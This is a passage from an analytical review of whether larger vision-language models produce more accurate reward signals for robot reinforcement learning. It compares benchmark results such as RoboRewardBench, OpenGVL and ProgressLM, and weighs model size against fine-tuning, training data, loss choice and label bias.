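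A much better test would be to score the labelled kneeling images with the CLIP models that Cherti and colleagues trained, which would take little compute because it wouldn't require training any policies. Those models come in several sizes, were trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs, and saw 3, 13 or 34 billion examples during training, although the team could do only a few runs at the largest sizes. Comparing the models' scores would separate the effect of size from those of data and training length.

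### The Playhouse experiment

Baumli and colleagues avoided several of these problems. Their simulator provides the ground truth, so no author had to rate anything, and their agents learned many goals instead of one. In Playhouse, the agent has a first-person view of a randomly generated home and must find an object, lift it, or pick it up and put it down near another object. A single policy learned all the goals in a family from the yes-or-no CLIP reward alone, and the researchers tested it on goals it had not trained on.

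In the offline experiment, several CLIP models scored a fixed collection of Playhouse recordings. The precision-recall curves improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the online experiment, agents were trained on each model's rewards. The models that had been more accurate on the recordings also produced agents with higher true return on held-out goals.

This is decent evidence that accuracy on a fixed set carries over to policies, at least in this setting, but much weaker evidence about the effect of size. Baumli and colleagues used two kinds of image encoder, NFNet (a convolutional network) and Swin (a vision transformer), and present both in one trend without controlling for architecture. If the larger models are mostly of one kind and the smaller ones mostly of the other, the trend could reflect architecture. They also don't describe the CLIP models'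 training data, so differences in data could also explain the trend.

The results also appear only as curves, without exact values or the number of seeds. It is therefore impossible to judge whether the differences between agents exceed the usual variation between training runs, which is often large in reinforcement learning. The threshold at which each model gave a reward is also missing. An agent trains with just one of the thresholds that a precision-recall curve covers, so a model whose probabilities run low could produce a poor agent because the threshold was too high for it.

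Baumli and colleagues give the size of the whole vision-language model in their experiments section, but their conclusion attributes the improvement to the number of parameters in the visual encoder. This leaves some doubt about which size matters. The two probably rise together in these models, but they needn't in others. Baumli and colleagues also report a size comparison only for Playhouse, although they trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone too.

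Still, the two experiments agree, even though separate teams ran them with different simulators, different ground truths and different ways of turning similarity into a reward. For CLIP-style models, I take this as fairly good support for the first premise, that the larger model is usually more accurate on a fixed set of images. Neither experiment gives much support to the second premise, that size is the cause.

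### Later tests with CLIP-style encoders

Later studies have used other tasks and encoders, so none is a strict replication. The closest is *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also trained simulated humanoids. It replaced CLIP with ViCLIP, a similar model for video, so that the reward could depend on movement and not only on a pose. It tested two sizes of ViCLIP, with three seeds each. The table gives the mean return, out of a maximum of 1,000, and its standard deviation.

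| Task | No vision-language reward | ViCLIP-B (150 million parameters) | ViCLIP-L (428 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 918 ± 31 | 919 ± 29 |
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 517 ± 383 | 749 ± 57 |
| Slide | 515 ± 106 | 779 ± 25 | 735 ± 143 |
| Sit (hard version) | 512 ± 155 | 690 ± 234 | 757 ± 109 |

Luo and colleagues note that the larger model did better on three of the four tasks and take this as confirmation of the scaling law, but the results don't support that. On standing, the difference is less than one point in a thousand. On running it is large, but a standard deviation of 383 around a mean of 517 suggests that one of the three runs scored very low. That difference is only about one standard error, and the others are smaller. S3D, an encoder of a different design, did about as well as ViCLIP-L, averaging 776 over the four tasks against 790.

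The encoder can also have only a small effect in this design. Luo and colleagues use ViCLIP's scores to train a small network that rates the humanoid's states, then add that network's output to the simulator's own reward for the task. When they removed the simulator's reward, returns fell below 10 on all four tasks. This experiment therefore compares two encoder sizes when the visual reward supplements another reward, while Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes with the visual reward as the only one.

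One of Luo and colleagues' baselines adapts the humanoid method and scores single images with ViT-H-14, which has 986 million parameters, more than twice as many as ViCLIP-L. On running, the policy trained with this baseline scored 15, far below the 648 of a policy trained without a visual reward. The baseline differs in more than the encoder, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size. But a plausible explanation for the low score is that rewarding the humanoid for looking like a runner in a still image encourages it to hold one pose, and a better image encoder wouldn't change that.

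Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, swapped a CLIP model of 151 million parameters for one of 428 million in a simulated racing task, where the CLIP score was a bonus added to the ordinary reward. The average collision cost was 22.5 with the smaller model (five seeds) and 26.9 with the larger (three seeds), a difference within the noise. I wouldn't count this against scaling, because none of the policies they evaluated in this environment completed even one stage of the route, and a car that hardly moves has few collisions. The larger model's runs also earned only half as much total reward, but that total includes the CLIP bonus, so it doesn't measure driving alone.

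*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy alone, testing whether models could match videos of household and Minecraft tasks to the right descriptions. Given eight frames per video, CLIP clearly beat ViCLIP on general sequences of actions. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's larger scale, arguing that the models otherwise differ very little. That conclusion seems hasty, since ViCLIP learned from videos and CLIP from still images. CLIP also improved with more frames and no change in size. Neither model did much better than the baseline when the descriptions differed only in the order of the actions. For CLIP this was inevitable at any size, because the method averages the vectors of the frames and so discards their order.

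Small models can also be good enough. *Reward-Zero* (2026) builds its reward on ViT-B/32, one of the smallest CLIP models in common use. On a tiny benchmark of 18 steps forward in a task, scoring images directly with this model worked better than having a vision-language model write captions first, and it was about 400 times faster. The signal got noisier when the relevant objects were small or partly hidden. To fix this, *Reward-Zero* suggests ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into finer patches. This changes resolution more than model size, so a comparison based only on parameter counts would miss it.

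The clearest evidence against a simple size effect comes from outside robotics, in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025). The policy is a language model that writes code to draw a picture, and the reward is the similarity between the picture and the requested description. The researchers compared encoders with this similarity as the only reward, and checked the drawings by asking questions about their content. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a later model of the same type, consistently improved the answers. Size had much less effect. CLIP's ViT-L/14 was only marginally better than the much smaller ViT-B/32, and the large SigLIP scored a few points lower than the base version, although training with it produced more varied drawings. The final system uses the base version of SigLIP.

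## Generative models of different sizes compared

Developers usually release generative models in several sizes at once, which makes it easier to compare models from the same family. These comparisons isolate the effect of size better than the comparison of CLIP models in the kneeling experiment did. In most families, the smallest model is clearly the least accurate. Above about 8 billion parameters, accuracy improves less consistently with size, and in several comparisons the larger model is less accurate.

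### Scores on RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues ran 22 models, including the two they had fine-tuned, on RoboRewardBench, a benchmark of 2,831 robot episodes. A thousand episodes come from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies on tasks they choose and score how far each attempt gets. The rest come from 22 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations.

The table gives the mean absolute error for the families with several sizes. "B" stands for billion parameters, and lower is better.

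| Family | Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |
| | 7B | 1.172 | 1.035 |
| | 32B | 1.137 | 1.064 |
| | 72B | 0.991 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| | 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| | 30B | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | nano | 1.295 | 1.290 |
| | mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| | full | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite | 0.990 | 1.136 |
| | Flash | 0.943 | 1.190 |
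| | Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Qwen2.5-VL fits the scaling claim best, since its overall error falls with each increase in size. But about 70% of the total improvement comes from going from 3 to 7 billion parameters. The next increase more than quadruples the size but lowers the error by only 0.035.

A difference that small could easily be noise. If the errors within each dataset have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error is roughly 0.02 for a model's overall score and 0.03 for the difference between two models. The second figure is probably a little too high because the models all scored the same episodes. By this estimate, neighbouring Gemini models are hard to tell apart, though Pro is better than Flash-Lite. Google and OpenAI don't publish parameter counts for these models, so we can only infer their order of size from their names and prices.

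Qwen3-VL improves from 4 to 8 billion parameters but not from 8 to 30 billion. The 30-billion model's score is weak evidence of what an ordinary model of that size would achieve, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Lee and colleagues list it as "30B", but the Qwen Team's technical report gives its full name as 30B-A3B, meaning that it uses about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than half as many as the 8-billion model.

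In the GPT-5 family the order reverses, and the mini model beats the full one by 0.12, well outside the noise. The newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had errors of 0.901 and 0.887, both worse than the original GPT-5. Newer releases did help a good deal in the Qwen family, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beats the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

Some of these comparisons depend on how Lee and colleagues average the results. Their overall score weights all 23 datasets equally, so one dataset with 19 episodes counts as much as RoboArena with 1,000. If the published errors for each dataset are averaged so that every episode counts equally, the three Qwen3-VL models have errors of 1.01, 0.89 and 0.95. The 30-billion-parameter model is then clearly behind the 8-billion one. GPT-5 mini stays ahead of the full GPT-5, at 0.76 against 0.90, but the full model no longer beats the 8-billion Qwen3-VL.

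Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned model ranked first despite having only 8 billion parameters. Its error was 0.665, just ahead of GPT-5 mini.

### GPT-5 mini and the labels

GPT-5 mini's second place is somewhat suspect because the model helped make the test. Open X-Embodiment consists of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create the failures, partly by cutting videos short and partly by changing a video's instruction. For example, if a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which makes the same video a partial success.

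GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A text model from the Qwen family wrote the instructions. GPT-5 mini then checked whether each score matched the video, and the researchers discarded the examples that failed. One human annotator accepted or rejected each remaining example in the test set. The annotator's screen showed the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's written reason for approving it.

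This procedure could favour GPT-5 mini in two ways. An annotator who has just read a plausible explanation is more likely to accept a wrong score. The automatic check also removes examples on which GPT-5 mini disagrees with the label, which would favour it even if every human judgement were correct. Suppose GPT-5 mini and another model each misjudge 20% of episodes, independently of each other. If the check removes every episode that GPT-5 mini misjudges, GPT-5 mini gets all the remaining ones right, while the other model still gets 20% wrong. GPT-5 mini's error is 0.691, which is not close to zero, so the actual effect must be much weaker, evidently because approving a proposed score is easier than producing the right one unaided.

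RoboArena offers a partial check because people assigned its scores. GPT-5 mini didn't propose the labels, though it may still have filtered the episodes. On the Open X-Embodiment datasets, GPT-5 mini has an error of 0.683 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has an error of 0.894. On RoboArena, the errors are 0.862 and 0.847, so GPT-5 mini's lead disappears. This is what one would expect if the labels favoured GPT-5 mini, but RoboArena also differs in using a single type of robot and containing real failures.

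The label problem doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini beats the full GPT-5, because mini's lead is larger on RoboArena (0.166) than on the other datasets (0.118). The full model seems to be worse at this test, at least with the settings that Lee and colleagues used.

### How good is an error of 0.9?

Always answering 3 gives an error of 1.2 if the five scores are equally common, but Lee and colleagues don't report how common each score is. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), Jeung, Yoon and colleagues built another benchmark from the same episodes and found that the scores were skewed towards 1. They don't give the exact share of 1s, but it is possible to work out how much the skew could matter.

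Let $p$ be the share of episodes with a true score of 1, and suppose the other four scores are equally common. The errors from three constant answers are then

$$\text{always 1: } 2.5(1-p),\qquad \text{always 2: } 1.5-0.5p,\qquad \text{always 3: } 1+p .$$

| Share with score 1 | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
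| 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

When all scores are equally common, a model that ignores the video and always answers 3 has an error of 1.2. A moderate skew in the scores makes the best constant answer slightly worse, and its error falls below 1.2 only when more than about 52% of the episodes have a score of 1. Unless the skew is that strong, most of the models are better than a constant answer, but not by a wide margin. An error of 0.9 is only about a quarter lower than 1.2.

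Among the smallest models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B (1.607) is about as accurate as choosing scores at random, and GPT-5 nano (1.295) is close to the best constant answer. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in FailBench was also close to chance. So the steepest part of the size trend is largely the difference between models that can't do the task and models that can do it moderately well. This supports using a model above some minimum size, but it is much weaker evidence that going from 30 billion parameters to 300 billion helps.

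Jeung and colleagues removed the skew by resampling the episodes so that each score accounts for roughly a fifth of the total. They also had a language model reword each instruction in several ways, and discarded any rewording that changed the meaning. They used the rewordings to measure contradictions, which they define as cases where the same episode gets a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. In one case, the score changed from 1 to 5 when "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

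The table averages their results over three kinds of rewording. The error measures how far a model's average score across the wordings is from the true score.

| Family | Model | Error | Episodes with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 1.02 | 15% |
| | 8B | 0.98 | 20% |
| | 32B | 0.86 | 16% |
| | 235B (22B active) | 0.91 | 23% |
| Gemma-3 | 12B | 1.10 | 16% |
| | 27B | 1.24 | 26% |
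| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 55% |
| | Flash | 0.91 | 55% |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is a better guide to the effect of size than the 30-billion one because it uses all its parameters. It is more accurate than the 8-billion model, so the plateau on RoboRewardBench may well have been an effect of the 30-billion model's mixture-of-experts design. The 235-billion model is slightly less accurate than the 32-billion one, but accuracy rises with the number of active parameters across all four models.

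In Google's open Gemma-3 family, by contrast, the 27-billion-parameter model is less accurate than the 12-billion-parameter model and gives contradictory answers more often. With balanced labels, its error is 1.24, no better than always answering 3. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, with an error of 1.25, is also no better than always answering 3.

Larger size doesn't seem to reliably make the scores more stable. Jeung and colleagues conclude that contradictions tend to increase with size within a model family. That holds for Gemma-3, but for Qwen3-VL the rate rises, falls and rises again, and the 32-billion-parameter model has fewer contradictions than the 8-billion-parameter model for all three kinds of rewording. A low rate isn't always a good sign, since a model that gives every episode a 3 has no contradictions.

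These figures also appear to cover only about 425 of the benchmark's 2,390 combinations of an episode and a kind of rewording, since the published contradiction rates are all multiples of 1/118, 1/167 or 1/140, depending on the kind of rewording. If so, the gap between the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models could easily be due to chance, while the reversal in Gemma-3 is probably real.

### Putting frames in order

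OpenGVL tests a different skill, estimating task progress from images. Budzianowski and colleagues took 50 episodes from each of four public robot datasets, showed each model 15 shuffled frames per episode, and asked for the percentage of the task completed in each frame. The value-order correlation (VOC) measures how well these percentages recover the frames' true order. The table gives results for prompts without worked examples.

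| Model | Door opening (NYU) | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
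| GLM-4.1V-Thinking 9B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Cosmos-Reason1 7B | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Budzianowski and colleagues conclude that VOC improves with model size, and on average it does in both the Gemma and Qwen families. But with 15 frames and 50 episodes, random answers would usually give a VOC within about 0.08 of zero. On the last two datasets, every Gemma and Qwen model scores within that range except the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which is barely outside it on one of them. The evidence for the trend therefore comes from the other two datasets, and on one of these the 27-billion-parameter Gemma does slightly worse than the 12-billion one.

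The last three models in the table write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Two of them, GLM and MiMo, from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Xiaomi, beat both of the larger models on average with about a quarter to a third of the parameters. Reasoning alone can't explain this, because the third, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1, is similar in size and scores close to chance. The advantage also shrinks when the prompt includes two worked examples, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma averaging 0.30, GLM 0.31 and MiMo 0.35.

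Google's closed models had higher scores than any of these. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.55, with Pro ahead on all four datasets. The gap was much clearer than on RoboRewardBench, where the two models were 0.09 apart.

A high VOC is seriously limited as evidence about rewards because the test contains only successful demonstrations. A model that assumes every robot succeeds can still put the frames in the right order. Results in *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the problem. The team collected 54 videos of a two-armed robot, half of them failures, and compared two ways of prompting Gemini 3 Flash. Asking the model directly for progress, with the frames in order, gave a VOC of 0.96. Using one call to describe the video and another to score the description gave 0.91.

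The result reversed when the test was to rank successful attempts above failed ones. The direct prompt scored 0.44 and the two-step prompt 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing between the prompts by VOC would have selected the one that was worse at detecting failure. OpenGVL's scaling result may still hold for failed attempts, but OpenGVL can't establish that.

### Judging progress from one image

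*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by removing the video. Its benchmark shows a model a complete demonstration of a task, as either pictures or written steps, and then a single image from which the model must estimate how much of the task is complete. The benchmark has 3,325 such images from 240 robot recordings, each labeled by its position between marked steps in the recording. The labels were produced without a language model, so GPT-5 mini has no obvious advantage here.

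Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The open models have 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results averaged across picture and text demonstrations. The error is a normalised percentage, and the rank correlation measures whether the estimates for one recording are in the right order.

| Family | Model | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 39.0 | 0.20 |
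| | 7B | 36.5 | 0.27 |
| | 32B | 40.8 | 0.36 |
| | 72B | 32.9 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 61.9 | undefined |
| | 4B | 33.4 | 0.48 |
| | 8B | 29.4 | 0.51 |
| | 32B | 22.6 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B | 40.4 | 0.12 |
| | 14B | 52.3 | −0.06 |
| | 38B | 30.8 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | mini | 20.9 | 0.71 |
| | full | 21.3 | 0.73 |
| ProgressLM | 3B | 17.5 | 0.77 |

The Qwen3-VL results are the best evidence for the first premise in any of these benchmarks. All four models are dense, both measures improve with each increase in size where both are available, and the gain from 8 to 32 billion parameters is substantial. Together with the results on the balanced version of RoboRewardBench, they are fairly good evidence that the 32-billion model is more accurate than the 8-billion one.

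Accuracy improves less consistently with size in the other open families. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rank correlation rises steadily with size, but the error hardly changes until the 72-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion model ranks images better than the 7-billion one, but its scores are less accurate. In InternVL3.5, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the 14-billion model is worse than the 4-billion one on both measures. The 38-billion model looks better, but it gave no score for about 40% of the images that had a correct answer, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

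Part of the irregularity comes from how the models use the scale. Zhang and colleagues found that many models gave mostly 0% or 100%, repeated a few numbers, or stayed around 50%. The smallest Qwen3-VL model's rank correlation is undefined for written demonstrations, which they attribute to this kind of collapse. A larger model may track the robot's progress better and still score badly because it reports that progress in a few coarse steps.

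GPT-5 mini was clearly ahead of the full GPT-5 on RoboRewardBench, but the two are practically tied on the other benchmark, so some of that lead may have come from RoboRewardBench's labels. Neither benchmark suggests that the full model is better.

The most accurate model in the table has only 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues made it from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which has an error of 39.0 as released. They first trained it on 25,000 examples of finding the closest step in the demonstration and then estimating progress relative to that step. They then used reinforcement learning on another 20,000 examples, rewarding the model for choosing the right step and giving an accurate percentage. The error fell to 17.5, which is lower than GPT-5's.

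The training and test tasks didn't overlap, but both involved similar robot manipulation, so the result shows how well a small, specialized model can do on tasks like those it was trained on. It doesn't show that 3 billion parameters are enough in general. Still, this training improved the 3-billion-parameter model's reward accuracy more than any increase in size did among the other models in its family.

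Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version, which did worse than the 3-billion version, although they write that their method scales effectively with model size. With written demonstrations, the larger model had an error of 26.6 against 21.2 and a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.64. With pictures, its rank correlation was 0.86 against 0.90. It had only one pass of reinforcement learning because of limited computing power, which may be why it did worse.

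### Models released in 2026

Most of the models in these tables date from 2025, and newer ones are much better. Memmel and colleagues list an error of 0.66 on RoboRewardBench for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and 0.63 at its highest reasoning setting. A general-purpose model has therefore caught up with the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that led the original ranking. Memmel and colleagues' own two-step prompt also reaches 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model.

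This is weak evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-5.5 is, and the errors for GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 are 0.811, 0.901, 0.887 and 0.66. The prompt also matters, since the two-step method lowered Gemini 3 Flash's error from 0.92 to 0.70 without changing the model. The method's instructions for RoboRewardBench include nearly the same rule for separating a 3 from a 4 that GPT-5 mini was given when it checked the labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the model how the labels were made.

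Memmel and colleagues tried their method with 28 models from four families and found that ranking accuracy rose with capability in every family. But they measured capability by price per token, which depends on the developer's margins and hardware as well as on model size, and newer models often cost less for the same quality. The Gemini models show how much the release date matters. The test is to rank optimal, suboptimal and failed attempts at a task, and higher scores are better.

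| Model | Direct prompt | Two-step prompt | Two-step prompt, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 0.620 | 0.591 |

With the direct prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro are equally accurate, and the newer 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro are both far more accurate. With the two-step prompt, Pro is more accurate than Flash in most cases, but 3.5 Flash does slightly better than 3.1 Pro with less reasoning. Moving to a newer generation improves accuracy much more reliably than moving from Flash to Pro. Price would be a poor guide to accuracy even among these models, since scoring one video cost about 6 cents with 2.5 Pro and 3.5 cents with the more accurate 3.1 Pro.

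Newer models have probably gained a better understanding of what happens during a manipulation task. *Robo2Process* (2026) found that models that did better on questions about the course of a robot's task also tended to have lower error on RoboRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across 11 open models. Eleven models is a small sample, and general ability could explain both results. But differences in this understanding would explain the uneven size trends, since adding parameters usually improves it and better training can improve it without adding any.

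Newer models may also score higher because they were trained on the test data, a problem that will get worse as these benchmarks age. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from autumn 2026, reached 0.734 on the same ranking test, the highest score Memmel and colleagues report. Unlike the other recent models, it did about as well with the direct prompt as with the two-step one. But on videos that Memmel and colleagues had collected themselves, the two-step prompt still helped it considerably. They suspect that Google had trained the model on the public test data, which would partly explain its record score.

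## Model size against training data and the way the score is read out

Model size is one cause of more accurate rewards, but in experiments that changed one thing at a time, other changes have often mattered more. Doubling a reward model's parameters lowers its error less than fine-tuning it on suitable examples does. Changing how the score is read out can move an 8-billion-parameter model from far behind a leading closed model to well ahead of it. The best argument for scale is that the good small reward models all started from an extensively pretrained general model.

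### Fine-tuning compared with doubling the size

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the same data. The table shows how much each change lowers the mean absolute error on RoboRewardBench.

| Change | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| 4B to 8B, both as released | 1.032 to 0.892 (−0.140) | 0.929 to 0.847 (−0.082) |
| 4B to 8B, both fine-tuned | 0.845 to 0.665 (−0.180) | 0.806 to 0.768 (−0.038) |
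| Fine-tuning the 4B model | 1.032 to 0.845 (−0.187) | 0.929 to 0.806 (−0.123) |
| Fine-tuning the 8B model | 0.892 to 0.665 (−0.227) | 0.847 to 0.768 (−0.079) |

The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model is more accurate than the released 8-billion-parameter model in both columns. On the full benchmark, the larger model also gains slightly more from fine-tuning than the smaller one.

The RoboArena results are weaker evidence that size helps. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model leads by only 0.038 on RoboArena, which is too little to distinguish from noise on 1,000 episodes, compared with 0.187 on the Open X-Embodiment datasets. GPT-5 mini helped label both the training and test data for Open X-Embodiment, whereas people scored RoboArena. The larger model may therefore lead on Open X-Embodiment partly because it learned GPT-5 mini's scoring patterns more thoroughly. The benefit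 of fine-tuning may be overstated for the same reason, since it is three times as large for the 8-billion-parameter model on Open X-Embodiment as on RoboArena.

### Made-up failures

Open X-Embodiment's demonstrations would all score 5 as they are, so Lee and colleagues turn them into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. They write a separate instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and cut videos at an early, middle or late point.

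Each method keeps the model from predicting the score from one input alone. The video isn't enough when it appears with several instructions and a different score for each, nor is the instruction when it appears with both complete and shortened videos.

To measure the effect, the researchers retrained the 4-billion model without some of these examples.

| Training data for the 4B model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
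|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Leaving out the shortened videos worsens the result by 0.230, more than the 0.180 that separates the two fine-tuned sizes, and makes the model slightly worse than it was before any fine-tuning. Without any made-up failures, the model becomes much worse, presumably because it learns that a video resembling Open X-Embodiment always deserves a 5. So the benefit of fine-tuning comes from particular kinds of example.

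These figures probably exaggerate how useful the made-up failures are. The benchmark's failures were made with the same two methods, so a model trained without shortened videos is tested on a kind of example it wasn't trained on. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the three fine-tuned versions differ by at most 0.016. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures are too narrow to teach a general reward model, which is plausible, since they all come from one type of robot. But a different test is needed to show whether made-up failures help with real failures on other robots.

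### Results on unfamiliar robots

Liang and colleagues recorded failed, partly successful and successful attempts on six robot set-ups at three universities. None of the models they compared had been trained on these recordings. They measured how well each model's final reward ranks attempts at the same task, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a general reward model on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people. Another model, VLAC, is available in two sizes.

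| Model | Parameters | Training data | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 4B | 45,000 episodes | 0.50 |
| RoboReward | 8B | the same 45,000 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | 4B | the same 45,000 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 4B | over 1 million | 0.64 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 8B | 35 million samples | 0.45 |
| VLAC | 2B | 300,000 episodes | 0.08 |
| VLAC | 8B | 300,000 episodes | 0.05 |

Neither of the two size comparisons favours the larger model. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward beats the 4-billion one on two of the six set-ups, ties on one and loses on three. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to judge whole episodes, but Liang and colleagues ran it on one frame at a time, which may have hidden a real difference between the sizes. Still, the large gap between them on RoboRewardBench doesn't appear on these robots.

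Robometer does better than RoboReward when both are trained on the same 45,000 episodes and start from the same 4-billion-parameter base model. The main difference is that Robometer learns from pairs of videos, ranking a success above a failure, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a normal video above one that is partly rewound. This lets it learn from a failed attempt that has no score, as long as there is a better attempt to compare it with. On RoboRewardBench, this version of Robometer has an error of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the 4-billion RoboReward and 0.67 for the 8-billion one. Changing the training method therefore reduces the error by 0.10, more than half of the 0.18 reduction from doubling the model size.

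Training Robometer on more than twenty times as many episodes raises its ranking score from 0.55 to 0.64. The gain is useful but modest for so much data, and the score falls in two of the six set-ups. The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on progress labels alone, its ranking score averaged only 0.29. Adding comparisons between videos raised the average to 0.51, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64.

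Robo-Dopamine's low position also suggests that the number of training samples is a poor guide to accuracy, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. The model normally receives a picture of the goal, which Liang and colleagues left out so that all models had the same input. The number of samples also differs from the number of episodes, and Liang and colleagues put the dataset behind Robo-Dopamine at about 100,000 trajectories.

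Liang and colleagues also compared two models of the same size, the plain 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and Robometer, by fine-tuning both on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot successes and failures. With all parameters trained, the plain model's ranking score was 0.10 and Robometer's was 0.80. Robometer scored 0.44 even before this fine-tuning. Its earlier training on robot rewards made a large difference here, with no change in the number of parameters.

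### The training objective

A model's training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training minimizes. Published reward models often differ in loss, data and base model at once, so it is hard to tell why one beats another. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) kept the data and base model fixed and changed only the loss.

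Their base model was the base-size version of SigLIP2, a CLIP-style model. They fine-tuned it on 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, and tested it on three tasks that they had left out. The most accurate loss was also the simplest, a triplet loss. It takes the task description's vector $\mathbf{g}$, an image $\mathbf{x}_i$ from early in a demonstration and a later image $\mathbf{x}_j$:

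$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\; S(\mathbf{g},\mathbf{x}_i)-S(\mathbf{g},\mathbf{x}_j)+\delta\big).$$

$S$ is the similarity between two vectors and $\delta$ is a chosen margin. If the margin is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.20 for the early image and 0.25 for the later one, the loss is 0.05. It reaches zero once the later image's similarity is 0.1 higher than the early one's. The model only has to learn that later images match the description better.

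In the main test, the model saw pairs of moments from random and mediocre attempts and had to pick the one with the higher true reward, so guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning with the triplet loss gave an average accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 66.4% and 52.1% for the losses used in two earlier methods, R3M and LIV. SigLIP2 without fine-tuning scored 46.9%.

Scores differed by 17 points between losses at one model size, so differences between published models can't be assumed to come from their size. The spread probably isn't a fair measure of LIV, though, because Roy and colleagues rebuilt the older methods in simplified form, and LIV's training was unstable until they gave it its own learning rate. The triplet loss is also not clearly better than R3M. Their value-order correlations (VOC) averaged 0.63 and 0.61, a difference well within the variation between demonstrations. No loss helped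 much with opening a door, which requires the robot to reach the handle and then pull. Averaged over the three camera views, every VOC on that task was between −0.31 and 0.14.

### Diminishing returns

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for a different purpose, judging computer-generated videos, but used the same data for all three model sizes. The base models were InternVL3 with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail, and the reward model had to score passes above fails. The table gives the percentage of pass-fail pairs ordered correctly, for videos like those in training and for videos from other generators.

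| Parameters | Physical quality, familiar | Physical quality, new generators | Match to text, familiar | Match to text, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 76.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| 8B | 78.5 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 63.5 |
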